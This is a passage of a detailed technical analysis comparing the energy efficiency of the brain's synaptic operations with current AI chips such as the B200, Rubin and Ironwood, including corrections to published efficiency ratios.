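Physics provides a ceiling that doesn't depend on how neurons work. At body temperature the Landauer limit is about 3 × 10^-21 joules per erased bit, so a brain that gives off 20 watts can erase at most

20 / (3 × 10^-21) = 7 × 10^21 bits per second

Sandberg published a looser bound of 1.6 × 10^22, but he used 1.3 × 10^-21 joules for the limit, which is less than half the correct value.

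This becomes a bound on FLOP/s only if one FLOP is enough to reproduce the effect of each erased bit, and the limit doesn't apply to steps that erase nothing. Carlsmith therefore doesn't consider the method conclusive, though he thinks it unlikely that a computer would need more than the bound. Real neurons appear to work far below it, since Levy and Calvert estimate that a neuron spends about 10^8 times the minimum energy on each bit. The bound still casts doubt on the highest estimates. A brain that carried out 2 × 10^21 additions and multiplications a second, as the seven-layer network implies, would exceed the limit if each erased just four bits.

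### How far to trust the range

Carlsmith's central range for the computing power needed to match the brain is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. He thinks 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, and puts the chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed at under 10%.

He has many doubts about these numbers. Experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low estimates. Neuroscientists can't record all the inputs to a single neuron at once, so they can't test their models of neurons on realistic inputs. By 1986 they had mapped the wiring of the worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons, but in 2020 nobody had yet built a simulated worm that behaved like a real one in a wide range of situations.

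Better data might not be enough either. Jonas and Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated microprocessor, in which they could observe and change anything, and still failed to work out how it processes information.

Estimates also depend heavily on whether an expert assumes, until shown otherwise, that a simple model is adequate or that every biological detail matters. Carlsmith leans towards simple models, and thinks the arguments for figures below his range are stronger than those for figures above it.

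### Counting messages instead of arithmetic

Computers also have to move data between their parts, and in large machines this often limits performance more than arithmetic does. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* therefore compares brains and computers by traversed edges per second (TEPS). Engineers measure TEPS by having a supercomputer search a huge random network and counting how many links it follows each second. In a brain, the links are synapses, and a spike that crosses one counts as one traversal:

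(1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses) × (0.1 to 2 spikes per second) = 0.18 to 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS

The best supercomputer of 2014 reached 0.23 × 10^14, just inside the brain's range.

AI Impacts argues that messages are easier to count than computations, because spikes carry most of the brain's long-distance signals. The comparison ignores signals inside a neuron and assumes that a spike carries no more information than one step of the search. Each point in the test network also has only about 32 links, while a neuron has several thousand.

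AI Impacts then converted its result to FLOP/s. The few computers it examined had about 1.7 billion TEPS for every 10^12 FLOP/s, and at roughly that ratio the brain comes to between 0.9 × 10^16 and 34 × 10^16 FLOP/s. These figures deserve little weight because the ratio reflects how slowly supercomputers move data. The computers could do almost 600 FLOPs in the time they took to follow one link, and nothing suggests that a brain has the same imbalance. Without the conversion, the TEPS figure is another count of synaptic events, and it agrees with Carlsmith's count because it uses nearly the same inputs.

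### From operations per second to operations per joule

Olin-Ammentorp (2025), in *More than MACs*, assumes 0.7 spikes per second, 10^14 to 10^15 synapses and one operation per synaptic event, and divides by the whole brain's 20 watts:

0.7 × 10^14 / 20 = 3.5 × 10^12 operations per joule

0.7 × 10^15 / 20 = 3.5 × 10^13 operations per joule

Sharma also uses 20 watts but starts from 10^15 to 10^17 FLOP/s:

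10^15 / 20 = 5 × 10^13 operations per joule

10^17 / 20 = 5 × 10^15 operations per joule

The two ranges don't overlap. The power is the same in both, so the difference comes entirely from the number of operations, and several combinations of assumptions can produce each number.

| Spikes per second | Synapses | Operations per event | Operations per second | Operations per joule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
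| 0.7 | 10^14 | 1 | 7 × 10^13 | 3.5 × 10^12 |
| 0.7 | 10^15 | 1 | 7 × 10^14 | 3.5 × 10^13 |
| 1 | 10^15 | 1 | 10^15 | 5 × 10^13 |
| 10 | 10^15 | 1 | 10^16 | 5 × 10^14 |
| 1 | 10^15 | 100 | 10^17 | 5 × 10^15 |

Many older estimates are high because they assume that neurons fire too fast. Merkle used 10 spikes per second, Bostrom 100 and Kurzweil 200, all more than Lennie's energy budget allows.

Energy use is also evidence against combining a high number of synapses with a high firing rate. At about 7 × 10^-15 joules per arriving spike, Olin-Ammentorp's upper figure of 7 × 10^14 events per second would take 4.9 watts, which is half the brain's ATP power and far more than Lennie's budget leaves for spikes. The lower figure of 7 × 10^13 events per second would take 0.5 watts, which fits easily within that budget.

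The number of operations per event is harder to estimate, because measuring energy can't show how much detail a simulation needs. Someone who believes that dendrites do a lot of computing can defend 100 or more operations per event without changing their estimates of the firing rate or the number of synapses. The top of Sharma's range depends on such a belief.

### Where the figure of 10^18 comes from

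Popular accounts often give the brain 10^18 operations per second, or one exaflop. In *Brain-Inspired Computing Can Help Us Create Faster, More Energy-Efficient Devices*, a blog post for the US standards institute NIST, Advait Madhavan writes that the brain does the equivalent of this on 20 watts. That would be 5 × 10^16 operations per joule, ten times the top of Sharma's range. When a reader asked how anyone had measured it, Madhavan cited an appendix to the 2008 roadmap and called its estimates back-of-the-envelope calculations. He said they ranged from 10^15 to 10^18, which puts the exaflop at the top of the range.

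Two entries in the Future of Humanity Institute appendix come to about 10^18. One, by Malickas, multiplies 10^11 neurons by up to 10,000 synapses and up to 1,000 spikes per second, a firing rate about a thousand times higher than the brain can sustain. The other divides each of 10^11 neurons into 10,000 compartments and assigns 1,200 FLOPs to each compartment. But according to another table in the roadmap, 1,200 FLOPs is only enough to run the Hodgkin–Huxley equations for one millisecond. Running them for a full second would bring the total to 1.2 × 10^21.

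The main text of the roadmap also gives 10^18 FLOP/s for simulating a network of spiking neurons. The roadmap assumes 10^15 synapses, 10 FLOPs per update and 1,000 updates per second, but these multiply to 10^19 FLOP/s. Such a simulation updates every synapse each millisecond, whether or not a spike has arrived. If each synapse receives one spike per second, 999 of every 1,000 updates happen without a new spike.

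Teams that simulate brains on supercomputers have published similar numbers. Carlsmith cites Ananthanarayanan and colleagues, who estimated in 2009 that simulating a human brain in real time would take more than 10^18 FLOP/s, and Henry Markram, who gave 10^18 for a very detailed simulation. Apart from Malickas's count, these are estimates of the computation a digital computer would need to imitate neurons, so dividing them by 20 watts does not give the brain's efficiency.

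### A range for the cortex

Both divisions used the synapses and power of the whole brain. For the cortex alone, Lennie's figures of 19 billion neurons with 17,500 synapses each give 3.3 × 10^14 synapses. His best estimate of the firing rate, 0.16 spikes per second, implies 5.3 × 10^13 synaptic events per second. Dividing by the 9 watts the cortex takes in as glucose gives 6 × 10^12 events per joule. His most generous rate, 0.94 spikes per second, gives 3.5 × 10^13 events per joule. Using the 4.9 watts of ATP power instead would raise both results by a factor of 1.8.

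Olin-Ammentorp's range of 3.5 × 10^12 to 3.5 × 10^13 operations per joule therefore applies to the cortex as well as the whole brain. It is the better-supported range, and the right one for comparing one synaptic event with one multiplication on a chip. The higher range, 5 × 10^13 to 5 × 10^15, is the efficiency a digital computer would need to reproduce the brain's abilities on 20 watts, if that takes 10^15 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith's best guess of 10^15 FLOP/s corresponds to the bottom of this range. Together the two ranges span slightly more than three orders of magnitude, from 3.5 × 10^12 to 5 × 10^15 operations per joule.

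## Measuring the efficiency of current AI hardware

According to its data sheet, a leading AI chip can perform about 2 × 10^12 16-bit operations per joule. In a working data centre, it achieves between a sixth and a third of that, because its circuits are often idle until data arrives and the rest of the building also uses power. Data sheets can also give a figure eight times higher for the same chip, by using numbers with fewer bits and counting multiplications that the chip skips.

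### Where a chip's energy goes

Almost all present chips use CMOS, a technology in which pairs of transistors connect each wire either to the power supply or to ground. A high voltage on the wire stands for 1 and a low one for 0. Wires and transistors hold a little electric charge, and the amount they hold per volt is their capacitance, C. Switching a wire to 1 fills it with charge, and switching it back drains the charge away. At a supply voltage V, one such cycle uses

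energy = C × V²

Charging and discharging a wire once takes energy equal to its capacitance times the square of the voltage. Half of this energy becomes heat as the wire charges and half as it discharges. A millimetre of wire on a chip has a capacitance of roughly 0.2 trillionths of a farad, so each cycle takes about 10^-13 joules at 0.7 volts. Lowering the voltage from 1 volt to 0.7 roughly halves the energy.

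Transistors also leak a small current when they are off, so a chip uses energy even when idle. Designers who lower the supply voltage usually also have to lower the voltage at which transistors turn on, to keep the chip fast, and this increases the leakage.

Moving data uses the most energy, because a longer wire has more capacitance to charge. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from a review by the chip designer Bill Dally and colleagues. Adding two 32-bit numbers takes about 20 femtojoules (2 × 10^-14 joules), while fetching them from memory outside the chip can take 1.3 nanojoules (1.3 × 10^-9 joules), about 64,000 times as much. Within a chip, sending the two numbers one millimetre would take up to 6 × 10^-12 joules by the wire estimate above, or 300 times the energy of adding them.

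The ratio of 64,000 is too high for AI chips, though. It implies that fetching a bit from memory takes about 20 trillionths of a joule. Lenovo's technical library, Lenovo Press, lists the memory bandwidth of Nvidia's B200 chip as 7.7 terabytes a second. At 20 trillionths of a joule per bit, that traffic would take about 1,250 watts, more than the 1,000 watts the whole chip may draw. AI chips use less energy per bit because their memory is stacked right beside the processor, where the wires are short. Even if a fetch from these stacks took only a fifth as much energy, it would still take more than 10,000 times as much as the addition.

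Programmers get around the problem by using each number many times once the chip has fetched it. At its peak, the B200 performs 2.25 × 10^15 16-bit operations a second, while its memory can supply 3.9 × 10^12 16-bit numbers a second. Each number therefore has to take part in nearly 600 operations to keep the arithmetic circuits busy. Multiplying large matrices, which is most of the work in an AI model, makes this possible because every row of one matrix is multiplied by every column of the other. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) finds that memory bandwidth has grown more slowly than arithmetic speed, so newer chips have to reuse each number more times.

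Putting memory on the chip would shorten the distance data has to travel, but on-chip memory takes up a lot of space, at six transistors per bit. The H100, the Nvidia chip that came before the B200, has 84 megabytes of registers and cache on the chip and 80 gigabytes of memory beside it, according to Olin-Ammentorp. A model with 10 billion weights, the numbers it learns in training, fills 10 gigabytes at 8 bits each. That is more than a hundred times what fits on the chip, so the weights have to stream in from the memory beside it. Vahdat reports in *Our eighth generation TPUs* that Google's TPU 8i, a chip for running trained models, has 384 megabytes of on-chip memory, three times as much as its predecessor. That helps with data in constant use but is still far too little for a large model's weights.

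### Precision and sparsity

Halving the length of the numbers cuts the work of multiplying them to about a quarter, because the circuit works much like long multiplication on paper, where multiplying two n-digit numbers requires n² single-digit products. It also halves the data the chip must store and move. *AI infrastructure efficiency* (Huang and Patterson, 2026) reports that Google's chips get twice the throughput with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, with half the demand on memory bandwidth.

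The B200's specifications show the same doubling each time the number of bits is halved, from 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP/s at 16 bits to 4.5 × 10^15 at 8 and 9 × 10^15 at 4, all within 1,000 watts. At 64 bits, the precision that scientists use for simulations, the chip performs only 3.7 × 10^13 FLOP/s. It therefore performs about 240 times as many operations per joule at 4 bits as at 64.

A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, so each of those operations does less. This may not matter much for running a trained model. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA B200* reports that leading open models keep nearly the same accuracy at 4 bits as at 8. But comparing a new chip at 4 bits with an old one at 16 measures the change of format as well as the improvement in the chip. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that "Huang's law", a popular estimate of progress in Nvidia's chips, mixes formats in this way and gives nearly double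 the rate of improvement they measure.

Sparsity causes a similar problem. Since 2020, Nvidia's chips have been able to skip multiplications by zero when at least two of every four neighbouring numbers are zero. Nvidia counts the skipped multiplications as if the chip had performed them, which doubles the figure on the data sheet. Engineers call this the "sparse" rate and the rate without skipping the "dense" rate. A model whose numbers don't fit the pattern doesn't benefit from the skipping.

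Rubin, the successor to the B200, uses a more flexible scheme that picks out near-zero values as the model runs. Nvidia claims that most models can use it without changes, according to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). The evidence for its accuracy so far comes from Nvidia's own tests. The scheme raises Rubin's 4-bit rate from 35 × 10^15 to 50 × 10^15 FLOP/s, a factor of 1.4, so halving a sparse figure does not always give the dense one.

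Nvidia's documents don't all give performance without sparsity. For a machine with eight B200s, the *DGX B200 Datasheet* (2026) gives 4-bit rates of 144 × 10^15 FLOP/s with sparsity and 72 × 10^15 without. The *HGX B200 PCF Summary* gives only the higher rate, with an asterisk. A reader who divided that rate by eight and compared it with the H100's dense 16-bit rate would find a 13-fold rise in efficiency between the two chips, but the rise is 1.6-fold at the same precision and without sparsity.

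### Present chips

Dividing each chip's dense peak rate by its power gives the following figures, in units of 10^12 FLOP/J.

| Chip | Power used in the division | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 700 W, chip's rating | 1.4 | – | – |
| Meta MTIA | Chip's rating | 2.1 | – | – |
| Nvidia B200 | 1,000 W, chip's rating | 2.3 | 4.5 | 9.0 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 2,300 W, reported rating | 1.7 | 7.6 | 15 |
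| Google Ironwood | About 1,085 W, share of a full machine | 2.1 | 4.3 | – |

The H100 is the historical baseline. Its figure and that of MTIA, Meta's in-house chip, come from Epoch AI's October 2024 comparison. *To Store or To Regenerate?* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses Epoch AI's hardware dataset and gets 0.44 joules per 10^12 operations for the B200, which agrees with the specifications. Epoch AI explains that the dataset, which covers more than 180 AI chips, takes its performance figures from the manufacturers' data sheets, so this agreement doesn't independently confirm the specifications.

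The power figures for the two newest designs are less certain. Nvidia publishes Rubin's speed, but the 2,300-watt figure comes from the Tom's Hardware article *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct*, which says Nvidia raised the power from 1,800 watts. At 1,800 watts, Rubin's 16-bit efficiency would be 2.2 × 10^12 FLOP/J.

Google does not disclose the power of Ironwood, its seventh-generation AI chip, as the chip-industry site xpu.pub notes. Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)* gives the chip's speeds. The best available clue to its power is a Google statement, quoted in *Google Unveils Ironwood, Its Seventh-Generation Tensor Processing Unit for LLMs, Gen AI*, that a machine with 9,216 of the chips draws nearly 10 megawatts, or almost 1.1 kilowatts per chip. Some of that power probably goes to supporting equipment, in which case the chip alone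 is more efficient than the table shows.

Rubin is less efficient than the B200 at 16 bits and about 70% more efficient at 8 and 4 bits. Nvidia has evidently devoted the new chip's extra circuitry to low-precision arithmetic, so whether Rubin is an improvement depends on the precision a program needs.

The table omits Google's newer TPU 8t because Vahdat gives no power figure for it, only a claim of up to twice Ironwood's performance per watt. He also says a full TPU 8t machine reaches 1.21 × 10^20 FLOP/s, nearly three times the computing performance of the previous generation. According to StorageReview's *Google Announces TPU 8t Sunfish and TPU 8i Zebrafish*, that is a 4-bit rate. An Ironwood machine reaches 0.43 × 10^20 FLOP/s at 8 bits, so the near-tripling appears to compare two different precisions. If the TPU 8t, like the B200, runs half as fast at 8 bits as at 4, a full machine is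 only 1.4 times as fast as Ironwood's at equal precision.

### Correcting a published table

The figure of 4 × 10^12 FLOP/J for the B200 at 16 bits comes from Sharma's table of hardware efficiency, which labels all its Nvidia rows as sparse. The specifications support that label for some of the rows.

| Row in Sharma's table | Sharma, FLOP/J | From specifications, FLOP/J |
|---|---|---|
| B200, 16-bit | 4 × 10^12 | 4.5 × 10^12 sparse |
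| B200, 8-bit | 2 × 10^13 | 0.9 × 10^13 sparse |
| B200, 4-bit | 4 × 10^13 | 1.8 × 10^13 sparse |
| Rubin, 4-bit inference | 2.5 × 10^13 | 2.2 × 10^13 sparse |
| Rubin, 4-bit training | 1.8 × 10^13 | 1.5 × 10^13 dense |

The 8-bit and 4-bit rows for the B200 are about 2.2 times too high. Nvidia also sells a module with two of these chips, whose sparse rates are 20 × 10^15 FLOP/s at 8 bits and 40 × 10^15 FLOP/s at 4 bits. Dividing those rates by a single chip's 1,000 watts gives exactly Sharma's numbers, which may be how the error arose. The Rubin rows are within the uncertainty about the chip's power, but Nvidia describes the training figure as dense.

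The error reverses the ranking of the B200 and Rubin at 4 bits. Sharma's table shows the B200 as more efficient, and the paper attributes Rubin's lower efficiency to its higher power. With corrected figures, Rubin is more efficient at 4 bits, and the B200 is more efficient only at 16 bits.

### From the data sheet to the data centre

A chip's delivered efficiency is its peak efficiency multiplied by its utilisation (the share of peak speed it sustains) and divided by the overheads outside the chip.

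Good figures for utilisation are scarce. *From Chips to Grids*, a report by the think tank interface, criticises European monitoring for covering the electricity that data centres use but not how intensively they use their AI hardware. The example here assumes 40% utilisation. Vahdat's target of more than 97% "goodput" for the TPU 8t instead refers to the share of time that a machine spends on productive work rather than on failures and restarts. A chip can count as productive while most of its multipliers are idle for lack of data.

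Epoch AI estimated how much power a data centre needs, including overheads, for each watt that goes to the chips. It based the estimate mainly on the specifications of Nvidia's GB200 systems, which use B200-generation chips. The calculation below starts from the B200's peak dense 16-bit performance.

| Step | Factor | FLOP/J after this step |
|---|---|---|
| Peak of the chip and its own memory | – | 2.25 × 10^12 |
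| Utilisation, including waits for memory and network (assumed) | × 0.40 | 9.0 × 10^11 |
| Rest of the server: ordinary processors, their memory, links between chips | ÷ 1.53 | 5.9 × 10^11 |
| Network switches and management computers | ÷ 1.14 | 5.2 × 10^11 |
| Cooling and losses in power conversion | ÷ 1.40 | 3.7 × 10^11 |

The three overheads multiply to 2.44, so the chips get about 41% of the electricity. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), also from Epoch AI, likewise puts the chips' share at less than half. Other sources count different overheads. The DGX B200 machine draws up to 14.3 kilowatts for eight chips, or 1.8 kilowatts per chip, excluding building cooling, while SemiAnalysis gives roughly 1.7 kilowatts per chip "all-in".

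The figure of 3.7 × 10^11 FLOP/J is somewhat low because it assumes that the chip always draws its full rated power, and a chip draws less while it waits for data. If the B200 averaged 70% of its rated power and the overheads shrank in proportion, the figure would be 5.3 × 10^11 FLOP/J.

Google's measurements offer a rough check. Huang and Patterson report the carbon emissions of the company's chips in January 2026 per operation actually performed. Running Ironwood emitted 195 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per 10^18 operations, ignoring purchases of clean energy. The figure includes the host computers and cooling but not network equipment. Converting grams to joules requires an assumption about the carbon intensity of the electricity. At 300 to 450 grams per kilowatt-hour, a plausible range for a mixed grid, 10^18 operations took 1.6 to 2.3 million joules. That gives 4.3 to 6.4 × 10^11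 FLOP/J, or 20% to 30% of Ironwood's peak.

The same data show how much utilisation matters. Over 15 months, Google raised the average utilisation of an older chip, the TPU v5e, by 72%, and the chip's emissions per operation fell by 43%. Emissions per operation would have fallen by 42% if each chip had done 72% more work with the same total emissions. So the extra work seems to have added very little to each chip's total emissions, though changes in the electricity supply could also have contributed to the fall.

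A fair estimate of current hardware's efficiency in real use is therefore 3 to 6 × 10^11 FLOP/J at 16 bits, and perhaps twice that at 8 bits. Sharma's assumption of 10^12 FLOP/J for real workloads is reasonable for 8-bit work but high for 16-bit.

Makers have begun to quote figures for whole sites instead of chips, but this doesn't remove the difficulty. Nvidia says that a 100-megawatt data centre with 40,000 Rubin chips can reach 1.6 × 10^20 FLOP/s at 16 bits. That is 1.6 × 10^12 FLOP/J, almost the same as for the bare chip, even though the site's power includes cooling and networks. The site has only 2.5 kilowatts per chip, while Nvidia allows 227 kilowatts in its planning documents for a rack of 72 chips at the highest power setting, or 3.15 kilowatts per chip. At that level, 40,000 chips would need 126 megawatts before counting the building's cooling. The site stays within 100 megawatts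 because software holds many chips below their maximum power and moves power to the ones that need it, so it probably can't reach the peak speed at that power.

### Sharing the cost of loading a model

How much work a chip gets from each joule also depends on how many people are using it. A chatbot writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and for each token the chip has to read the model's weights from memory. With a single user, every weight it fetches takes part in just one multiplication and one addition, far short of the hundreds of operations needed to keep the circuits busy. Operators therefore group requests into a batch, so that one reading of the weights produces a token for every user in it. Olin-Ammentorp describes the energy this takes with a simple model:

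energy per token = (m × b + k) / b = m + k / b

Here b is the number of requests in the batch, k is the energy needed to load the weights once, and m is the energy each extra request adds.

An H100 running the 10-gigabyte model described earlier can read from memory at up to 3.3 terabytes a second, so loading the weights takes 3 milliseconds. At 700 watts, this uses 2.1 joules, which is the value of k. Each token needs one multiplication and one addition per weight, or 2 × 10^10 operations. At the chip's peak efficiency, these use 0.014 joules, which is the value of m.

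| Requests in the batch | Joules per token | FLOP/J |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 9 × 10^9 |
| 10 | 0.23 | 9 × 10^10 |
| 100 | 0.036 | 6 × 10^11 |
| 1,000 | 0.016 | 1.2 × 10^12 |

With one user, the chip runs at less than 1% of its peak efficiency, and it reaches half of its peak with a batch of about 150 requests. Real chips draw less than 700 watts while they wait for memory, so small batches use less energy than in the table. But real chips also have to read a stored record of each user's conversation, which can't be shared between users, so m is higher in practice and large batches improve efficiency less.

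Olin-Ammentorp plots benchmark results for 12 language models on H100 and B200 chips. As batch size grows, energy per token falls and then levels off, while the delay between tokens keeps rising. An operator who wants fast replies therefore has to use smaller batches and more energy per token, and at quiet hours there may be too few requests to fill a large batch. Because energy per token depends on the load, a figure for it is of little use unless the load is also reported.

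Nvidia advertises up to ten times as many tokens per megawatt from Rubin racks as from the previous generation. Rubin's dense 4-bit arithmetic is only 1.7 times as efficient, and its memory bandwidth is 8.3 terabytes a second per kilowatt, only slightly up from 7.7. Nvidia's claim is for highly interactive use, where the need for quick replies forces the older racks to run small batches. Much of the gain probably comes from choosing that use for the comparison and from faster links between chips. Operators who can wait to fill large batches will likely see an improvement much closer to 1.7 times.

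## Comparing the cortex with chips, operation by operation

Using the best-supported figures, the cortex performs roughly 4 to 40 times as many operations per joule as AI hardware does in real use. With other defensible inputs, the two are about equal, or the cortex is about 10,000 times as efficient. Published ratios range from near 1 to more than 10^8, mostly because researchers count different things.

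### Dividing one range by the other

The comparison divides the cortex's operations per joule by the hardware's, so a ratio below 1 means the hardware is more efficient. If one synaptic event counts as one operation, the cortex performs 3.5 × 10^12 to 3.5 × 10^13 operations per joule. If we instead count the operations a digital computer would need to match the brain's abilities, the range is 5 × 10^13 to 5 × 10^15. For hardware in use, the table uses 4 × 10^11 FLOP/J at 16 bits and twice that at 8 bits.

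| Hardware | FLOP/J | Synaptic events, low | Synaptic events, high | Matching abilities, low | Matching abilities, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin, 4-bit peak | 1.5 × 10^13 | 0.2 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 330 |
| B200, 8-bit peak | 4.5 × 10^12 | 0.8 | 7.8 | 11 | 1,100 |
| B200, 16-bit peak | 2.25 × 10^12 | 1.6 | 16 | 22 | 2,200 |
| In use, 8-bit | 8 × 10^11 | 4.4 | 44 | 63 | 6,300 |
| In use, 16-bit | 4 × 10^11 | 8.8 | 88 | 130 | 13,000 |

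The ratios span nearly five orders of magnitude. About three of those come from the cortex side of the comparison, and the rest from the choice of chip, precision and load.

The cortical figures describe living tissue at its average firing rate and include the energy it loses as heat, so they are best compared with hardware in use. 8-bit arithmetic is a closer match than 16-bit because synapses store only a few bits each. These two choices give the range of 4 to 44.

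Chip makers count a multiply-accumulate, which multiplies an input by a weight and adds the result to a running total, as two operations. Most brain estimates count a synaptic event as one operation. If a synaptic event does as much computation as a whole multiply-accumulate, the ratios in the two synaptic columns should be twice as large.

The rows for hardware in use are also based on each chip serving many people at once. Olin-Ammentorp points out that a brain is efficient without such batching, while handling a single stream of experience and responding immediately. With one user, the H100 in the earlier example got about 9 × 10^9 operations per joule, and the cortex gets 400 to 4,000 times as many. This ratio is more relevant to a robot that has to run its own model on its own chip.

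### Why published ratios disagree

Olin-Ammentorp compared the brain's synaptic events per joule with the operations per joule of 170 AI accelerators and found near parity. Most of the accelerators fall below even the low estimate for the brain, 3.5 × 10^12 events per joule, but some that use 4-bit or 8-bit numbers reach or pass it. If the trend continues, a digital multiplication could use no more energy than a synaptic event within a decade. Parity today depends on assuming the lower synapse count of 10^14, counting each synaptic event as one operation, and leaving out the energy used by the rest of the data centre. With 10^15 synapses, the brain is still up to ten times more efficient.

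Sharma puts the brain's lead at 1.5 to 3.5 orders of magnitude, mainly because of a higher count of brain operations. Dividing the cortex's 5 × 10^13 to 5 × 10^15 operations per joule by Sharma's 10^12 for hardware in real use gives 50 to 5,000, or 1.7 to 3.7 orders of magnitude, so the stated range is slightly low. Sharma's hardware table would also support a claim of near parity, because it lists the B200 at 4 × 10^13 FLOP/J for sparse 4-bit work, just below the bottom of the cortex's range.

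The factor of a million in Madhavan's essay for NIST comes from comparing a brain with Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge in the United States. Madhavan gives both 10^18 operations per second, so the ratio is Frontier's 20 megawatts divided by the brain's 20 watts. But Frontier's rating is for 64-bit arithmetic, which is far more precise than anything a synapse does. Replacing Frontier with AI hardware in use at 8 bits cuts the ratio from 1,000,000 to about 60,000. Replacing the brain's 10^18 operations per second with a count of synaptic events divides the ratio by a further 1,400 to 14,000, which leaves 4 to 44.

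Claims that the brain is eight orders of magnitude more efficient than computers need more correction. *Neuromorphic Computing*, a 2023 review by Jung, Kalcher and colleagues, says that the best supercomputers use 100 picojoules (10^-10 joules) per multiply-accumulate and the brain less than one attojoule (10^-18 joules). Both numbers come from Shastri, Tait and colleagues, whose *Principles of Neuromorphic Photonics* (2018) argues for brain-like chips that compute with light. For the brain, Shastri and colleagues multiplied 10^15 synapses by a maximum signal rate of 1,000 hertz to get 10^18 operations per second on 20 watts.

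That comes to 20 attojoules per operation, not less than one, so by their own inputs the brain is 5 million times more efficient, which is under seven orders of magnitude. Like Malickas's count, this one assumes a signalling rate about a thousand times higher than the brain can sustain. The figure for computers is also out of date, since a B200 at its peak needs about 0.9 picojoules for a 16-bit multiply-accumulate.

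An older estimate gives eight to nine orders of magnitude for a different reason. Hasler and Marr (2013), in *Finding a roadmap to achieve large neuromorphic hardware systems*, assumed that dendrites compute all the time, whether or not the neuron fires. They modelled a neuron's branches as a program that picks out known words in speech, and estimated that each neuron performs about 10^8 multiply-accumulates a second. With 10^12 neurons, the brain would perform 10^20 of these operations a second on 20 watts. This total is better read as the arithmetic a digital computer would need to imitate events in cells than as a count of the events themselves. The brain makes only enough ATP to spend about one molecule on each operation, which is too little for each to be a separate event in a cell.

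Hasler and Marr compared this with 32-bit arithmetic at 100 picojoules per multiply-accumulate, which they described as a wall for digital chips. By their figures, the gap shrinks to a factor of 3 × 10^7 with 8-bit arithmetic. Digital chips have since got well under 100 picojoules per multiply-accumulate.

*High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (Ma and Guo, 2025) also gives the brain an efficiency lead of eight orders of magnitude, using a different method. Its theoretical model puts the brain at 6 × 10^18 FLOP/s, with an efficiency of up to 79% relative to the Landauer limit. At 20 watts, that rate works out to 3 × 10^17 FLOP per joule, which is only five orders of magnitude above the B200's peak 16-bit efficiency. The 79% figure is also hard to reconcile with Levy and Calvert's estimate that a neuron spends 10^8 times the minimum energy on each bit.

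| Comparison | Stated lead of the brain | Brain's operations per second | Hardware's operations per joule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olin-Ammentorp | About 1 at the low end | 7 × 10^13 to 7 × 10^14 | Around 3.5 × 10^12, best low-precision chips |
| Sharma | 30 to 3,000 | 10^15 to 10^17 | 10^12, in real use |
| NIST | 10^6 | 10^18 | 5 × 10^10, 64-bit |
| Shastri and colleagues | 10^8 | 10^18 | 10^10 multiply-accumulates |
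| Hasler and Marr | 10^8 to 10^9 | 10^20 | 10^10 multiply-accumulates, 32-bit |

All five comparisons put the brain's power use at 20 watts. Their estimates of how many operations it performs vary by six orders of magnitude, while their hardware figures vary by less than three.

### Whether a synaptic event equals a multiplication

Even the lowest of these ratios depends on treating a synaptic event as one operation. In some ways this overstates what a synapse does, because a spike requires only an addition, which takes less energy than a multiplication. *Neuromorphic Decoding and Dynamical Image Reconstruction* (2026) uses standard energy figures for an older generation of chips, of 4.6 picojoules for a multiply-accumulate and 0.9 for an addition. For a network that reconstructs images from the spikes of retinal cells, it estimates that working with spikes cuts the energy about 70-fold.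 Replacing multiply-accumulates with additions accounts for a factor of 5.1, and skipping silent inputs accounts for a factor of 13.6.

A number inside an artificial neural network also resembles a firing rate more than a single spike. A neuron needs several spikes to convey a rate, so one multiplication on a chip may be equivalent to several synaptic events, as Carlsmith notes.

Synapses are imprecise and unreliable as well. Carlsmith collected estimates of the information in one synapse that go as low as a quarter of a bit, and some synapses may have only two distinguishable strengths. The chance that an arriving spike releases any transmitter is below 10% at some synapses and above 90% at others. Carlsmith suspects that much of this noise is a way to save resources, since a synapse with more release sites is more reliable. He expects a computer to need little extra arithmetic to imitate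 the noise. The neuroscientist Erik De Schutter told him it was an open question whether the brain controls the noise in more complicated ways.

Other features suggest that one operation is too few. The chance of release depends on how often the synapse has been active recently, and the timing of inputs affects whether the next cell fires. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Prof. Barak Pearlmutter*, Pearlmutter says he is unsure how many more FLOPs this would require. He thinks it might not be many, because a synapse probably stores very little about its past. He calls 100 full-precision FLOPs per event "pretty pessimistic".

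Synapses also store information. Olin-Ammentorp calculates that the brain's synapses, at 4.7 bits each, hold 59 to 590 terabytes, at least 200 times as much as the largest accelerator in the survey. The brain stores each weight where it uses it, so a fair comparison is between the energy of a synaptic event and the energy a chip uses for a multiplication plus a share of the energy it uses to fetch the weight. Synapses also change with use, whereas a trained model's weights stay fixed while a chip runs it.

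Dendrites are the largest uncertainty. Carlsmith cites one set of recordings from living animals in which dendrites produced spikes five to ten times as often as cell bodies did. If that is typical, a count of the spikes neurons send to each other misses a lot of activity. But more biological activity need not mean more arithmetic. Researchers think that a locust neuron involved in avoiding collisions uses its dendrites and cell body to take logarithms, multiply and add, which a computer can do directly in a few steps.

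Beniaguev and colleagues needed a seven-layer network to predict the output of one cortical neuron. As a test, they proposed training a real neuron to do something such a network can do, such as recognising handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence that neurons compute far more than simple models assume. The AI researcher Paul Christiano told Carlsmith he was very sceptical that a single neuron could do it.

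Counting one operation per event is a reasonable convention, and the arguments for a higher number are not strong enough to justify changing it. If the right number were ten, the cortex's lead over 8-bit hardware in use would be a factor of 40 to 440.

### Emulating neurons on a chip

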